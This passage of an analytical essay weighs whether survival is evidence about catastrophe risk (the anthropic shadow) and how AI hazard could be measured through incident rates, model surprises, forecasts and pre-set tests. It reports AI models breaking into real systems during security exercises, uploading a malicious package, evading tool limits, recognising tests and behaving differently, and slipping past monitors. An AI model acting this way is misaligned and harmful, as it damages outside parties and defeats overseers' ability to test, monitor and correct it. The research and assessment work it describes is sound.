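Survival may be even weaker evidence if people could not have observed anything else. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that records of the past make deadly catastrophes look rarer than they are, because nobody is alive to study the histories in which one killed everyone. They call these missing histories the anthropic shadow. Ćirković set out a simpler version of the argument in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

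Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and a 10% chance of leaving survivors, then out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption in that time and 50 have one that leaves survivors. Only 9% of the observers on these 550 planets find an eruption in their past, although the true chance of one is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

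The gap between the recorded rate and the true rate grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. If an eruption always killed everyone, every observer would find no past eruptions in the record, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Physicists had argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for some 4.5 billion years without setting off a disaster that would destroy the planet. On the anthropic shadow view, this record is not reassuring, because nobody would be here if such a disaster had happened.

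In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that this evidence is no weaker because they could not have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian named Jill who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings. Her finding that none has is good evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. An Earthling named Jack who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, so he should reach the same conclusion.

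Thomas traces the factor of 5.5 to confusing two questions. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was one half per period, he should expect to find eruptions in only one eleventh of past periods, given that he is alive. But finding eruptions in one eleventh of past periods does not mean he should put the chance at one half.

Among worlds that survive, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is about four times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is one half as it is if the chance is one eleventh. Ćirković and his co-authors describe this effect. But a world is about 280 times as likely to survive 11 periods at the lower chance. Together, the record and the world's survival favour one eleventh by a factor of about 72. One head in 11 coin tosses would favour a one-eleventh chance of heads over one half by the same factor.

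Ordinary survivorship bias is different. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher picked ten young people who ate the diet and all ten reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas's argument implies that Jack's case is like the second one, because Jack has learned that the Earth survived, and nobody selected the Earth for having survived.

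If Thomas is right, the rule of three still applies to disasters that leave no observers. He considers the collapse of the vacuum, a speculative event that would destroy every planet in its path. Because none has occurred in about 13.7 billion years, the rule limits such events to an average of at most one every 4.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier calculated a weaker limit of one every 2.5 billion years, using a method designed to avoid the anthropic shadow.

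The dispute is not quite over. Thomas acknowledges that his answer depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances, which philosophers dispute. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow against three objections. One of them relies on the self-indication assumption, the idea that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. The essay also concludes that the Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck and could be fragile enough for fairly small human actions to upset it.

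Thomas has the better argument about natural disasters, because the Martian and the Earthling agree on every fact about the eruptions. For nuclear war, the anthropic shadow may hardly matter. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as one in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. A war that killed 10 million would leave more than 99% of today's population alive to record it. The shadow could matter more for a war that killed nearly everyone, but the main weakness of the nuclear record is that it is short.

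The AI transition has an even shorter record, so the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference there. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour a hazard of 0.1% a year over 2% by a factor of 1.2 if survival counts, and would favour neither if it doesn't.

### A lower estimate without a known cause

A fall in the expected hazard is good news even if selection produced all of it. In the example with two kinds of world, the chance of surviving the next 50 years starts at 52%. For people who have already survived 50 years, the chance of surviving another 50 is 88%. They can reasonably save more for old age and start longer projects, even though the hazard in their world has not changed.

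Suppose that after a long quiet period people are confident that the hazard is 0.1% a year. They still don't know why it is so low, and they would need to know before changing anything. The technology may never have been very dangerous, or the hazard might be 5% a year without the inspections and controls that people maintain at great expense. Both explanations predict the same survival record, so people can't tell which is true from any number of quiet years.

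The controls would look less necessary the better they had worked, but if the two explanations are equally likely, removing the controls would raise the expected hazard from 0.1% to 2.55% a year.

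## Which measurements could show that AI risk is falling

Researchers can look for signs that the hazard from AI is falling by counting incidents smaller than a catastrophe, testing each new model and asking forecasters about the risk at later dates. They can't rely on counting catastrophes, because after the first one there would be no more to count. These measures are all indirect, and any of them could improve while the hazard was still rising.

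### Incidents per unit of use

In reliability-growth analysis, engineers developing a new machine log its failures as they repair it, to see whether the repairs are making it more reliable. The analysis uses the at^b formula for repaired machines, in which a b below 1 means the machine is failing less often over time.

Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents in their first year and a total of 150 by the end of their second. Doubling the time has multiplied the total by 1.5. If the total grows in proportion to time raised to the power b, then 2^b = 1.5, and b is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 0.58. If the trend continues, there will be about 40 more incidents in the third year. The rate then falls more and more slowly, because it halves only each time the total time grows about fivefold.

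A value of b well below 1 would be good evidence that risk had peaked if it lasted for years while AI models became much more capable. But growth in use can distort b. Suppose there are 100 incidents in the first year and 300 in the second, while use also triples. If b is calculated against time in years, it is 2, which looks like rapid deterioration. But total use and total incidents have both quadrupled, so b is 1 when calculated against use.

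The number of incidents per unit of use is a better guide than the yearly total to whether AI systems are becoming more reliable, but the danger to humanity depends on how many chances for disaster there are each year. If incidents per unit of use halve while use triples, the yearly total still rises by half.

Better detection can also make an improving system look worse. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 500 in the first year to 250 in the second, which again gives a b of 0.58. If developers notice 20% of them in the first year and 60% in the second, they will report 100 and then 150. The cumulative reported total rises from 100 to 250, which gives a b of 1.32.

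Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had this problem in 2026. In September, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

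The four incidents involved seven test runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, the rate was about 1 in 5. Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

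Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In Anthropic's wider search, only about 2% of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a second look.

The UK AISI figure is still the more useful of the two, because it comes from a known number of runs of a single evaluation. With 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. If a later model had no such incidents in 43 runs of the same evaluation, its rate would probably be below 7%, by the rule of three. That would be a clear improvement, at least in the situation the evaluation tests.

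In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of its web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

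Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents. It published them as part of an effort to report on its models' behaviour more often, and a company that reports more will include milder cases, so the lower severity does not by itself show a downward trend.

Developers and testers also changed how they detect and prevent incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that spots a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest security tests. By October it had resumed most of its testing with tighter control of internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

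These measures will probably improve safety by reducing the number of incidents, but the count will then provide little evidence of how newer models would behave if the controls failed. Because reporting, detection and internet access are all changing within a few months, nobody could calculate a meaningful b for 2026.

### Surprises in new models

A rough sign of step hazard is how often a new model does something serious that earlier tests gave no warning of. If step hazard were falling, such surprises would become rarer and milder even when each model was as large an advance as the last. Fewer surprises would not be evidence that advancing had become safer if the advances were also getting smaller.

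Misbehaviour rates for successive Claude models have fallen overall, but not steadily. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Mythos Preview's rate was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

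Mythos 5, a later model, was unusually reckless. In its security incident, it uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic reported that the still newer Mythos 5.2 reached outside a deliberately weakened test environment far less often than Mythos 5 had.

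The improvement since Mythos 5 is encouraging, but much of it concerns faults that Anthropic already knew about. Its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tested models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. It has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain. A lower score on the new test shows that later models are less likely to repeat this failure, but the next failure could come from a situation nobody has thought to test.

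The evidence would be more informative if a developer published its predictions for a new model before release and outsiders then checked them with tests the developer had never seen. Even then, there would be few models to learn from. After five generations without a serious surprise, the chance of one in the next generation could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If a newer model has the same tendencies but recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 1%, even though it is no safer in ordinary use.

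This is a practical concern for the November results. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be in an alignment test. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when it is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from software tools can reveal that a scenario is a test.

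A model may behave worse when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so their 30% rate of harmful actions could overstate the danger in real use. Recognising a test can bias results in either direction, and the size of the bias may differ between models.

Researchers can study the effect by changing the evidence given to the model. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it.

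Monitoring models in real use would avoid some of these problems, but it is getting harder too. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A fall in detected misbehaviour could therefore mean that monitors are missing more of it.

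### Capability against safeguards

An AI model may be safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or because its goals and the controls around it would prevent one. Either reason can lead to the same low risk rating, but a rating based on weakness will stop being valid as models improve.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in mid-2026 as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

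Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by METR's measure, the length of tasks AI models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

A simple calculation shows why this suggests that risk has not yet peaked. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something catastrophic (a 10% chance over a year), to be capable of it (0.1%) and to get past the safeguards (50%). The risk over the year is then 0.005%. If the chance that the model is capable rises to 10% and the other two chances stay the same, the risk rises a hundredfold to 0.5%. To keep it at 0.005%, developers would have to reduce the product of the other two chances by a factor of 100.

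Nobody knows how the capacity to cause a catastrophe grows with task length. If the two were proportional, better safeguards and alignment would have to remove about 17% of the remaining danger every month to keep the risk constant. That is twice what safety research achieves in Gan's baseline. The capacity could also grow much more slowly than task length, since many long software tasks have little to do with seizing power, or it could jump suddenly at some level of capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

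It is also becoming harder to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. If models become too capable for the available tasks to measure their limits, assessors lose part of the evidence for a low rating before anyone has shown that the safeguards are enough.

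Anthropic's own ratings of the risk from misaligned AI have gone up slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later the rating was "low". Neither label has a number attached, and the two reports may not cover exactly the same risk, so the change is only weak evidence of an increase, and certainly not evidence of a fall.

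AI research is also speeding up, partly because AI now does some of the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it.

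In a filing before its stock market launch, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's published findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the confidential version of its report. If Cotra is right and each advance has not become safer, the step hazard in any month is about twice what it would be at the earlier pace.

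After the peak, assessors would find that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nobody stopped it, but would still rate the risk as low because they had strong evidence about its goals and safeguards. In late 2026, METR's assessors had not reached that conclusion about Anthropic's models.

### Forecasts for different dates

Forecasters often give the probability of a catastrophe by some date. A single figure can't show a peak, because a 25% risk by 2100 could come almost entirely before 2040 or almost entirely after 2080. With two dates, it is possible to work out the hazard between them. If the probability is P₁ by the first date and P₂ by the second, the average hazard over the years between is

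ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] / number of years

Engineered pandemics provide a worked example because forecasters have estimated the risk by three dates. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) takes the estimates from a tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting, and the others were experts in the risks. They estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median was 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, which implies an average hazard between those dates of ln(0.92/0.8975)/50, or about 0.05% a year.

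The table applies the same formula to the other medians, counting from 2022, when the tournament took place:

| Period | Superforecasters, % a year | Experts, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the experts' figures, the hazard more than doubles and then falls by a factor of seven, which looks like a time of perils. The superforecasters' figures show only a slight fall after 2050. The experts' forecasts for non-engineered pandemics also imply a fall after 2050, from about 0.21% a year to 0.07%, so the experts may expect better medicine to protect people against both engineered and non-engineered pandemics.

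But the implied fall could also come from uncertainty about the hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the hazard is permanently 7% a year and a 90% chance that it is always zero. They should forecast a 7.5% risk over 20 years and 9.9% over 70. The formula converts those forecasts to a hazard of 0.39% a year for the first 20 years and 0.05% a year for the next 50, which is almost the same drop as in the experts' forecasts. The hazard is constant in both scenarios, so the whole drop comes from the selection effect among survivors.

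The median answers for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, so the hazard they imply for the years in between may not match anyone's view.

Forecasts for AI have the same problems, and showing a trend would require regular new forecasts. A forecast with a fixed end date falls automatically as the date approaches. Samotsvety's 2022 figure of 25% by 2100 corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.37% a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, a forecaster who still believed in that hazard would give 22%, so a drop of three percentage points would not show that the hazard had fallen.

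It would be better to ask forecasters every year about the risk over the next five years. If their estimates kept falling as AI became more capable, and the same people had correctly predicted incidents and test results, that would be fairly good evidence that the hazard was falling. Without such a record, it is hard to know whom to believe. Clancy estimates that the tournament's experts put the annual risk of extinction from these new biological dangers 140 times higher than the superforecasters did. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030, and nobody will be able to check the later forecasts for decades.

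### A test fixed in advance

If people choose their evidence after seeing the results, they can nearly always find some measure that has improved. Thresholds can also change for good reasons. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in its August report. Developers, governments and outside assessors could reduce this problem by agreeing now on what would count as evidence that the peak has passed.

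A reasonable test would require measured risk to stay low across several large gains in capability, such as three tenfold increases in the length of tasks that models can complete. At the pace METR reports, those increases would take about three years. Assessors would examine the models again after each increase, and the models would pass only if risk was low for some reason other than their being too weak to cause serious harm. One serious failure that nobody had predicted would restart the count of passes.

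Several passes would be much stronger evidence than several quiet years. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each test if the peak is behind us and a 60% chance if it is still ahead. Three passes in a row would favour the view that the peak has passed by a factor of about 4, and five by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.2 for the quiet decade in the earlier example. These pass rates are invented, and the factors would be smaller if every test missed the same problems.

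The models would also have to be unable to recognise the tests. Assessors could check this by mixing test transcripts with an equal number from real use and asking a model to sort them. With 400 transcripts, a model that was only guessing would usually get between 45% and 55% right. A model might hide its ability to tell them apart, so assessors should also give the task to other models and look for signs of recognition in the tested model's internal workings. Leading models would probably fail this requirement in late 2026, given what UK AISI and OpenAI report.

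All leading developers would have to take part, because one dangerous model could keep the total hazard high however safe the others were. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, but no Chinese developer did. A full test would also need to cover models that people can download and run without the developer's supervision.

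The assessors would need enough access to reach their own conclusions. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1% existential risk a month for each company depends on this. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, a regulator can enforce a rule about computing power by watching how companies use it, but a limit on hazard requires someone to assess the hazard itself.

METR's access varied widely between its two reviews of Anthropic's report. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its November work. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

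Anthropic's reason is understandable, since publishing such details could speed up the race. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its judgement would be easier to accept if the criteria were fixed in advance, because assessors would have less room to reinterpret an unclear result afterwards. They could still keep the details secret and publish whether each model had passed.
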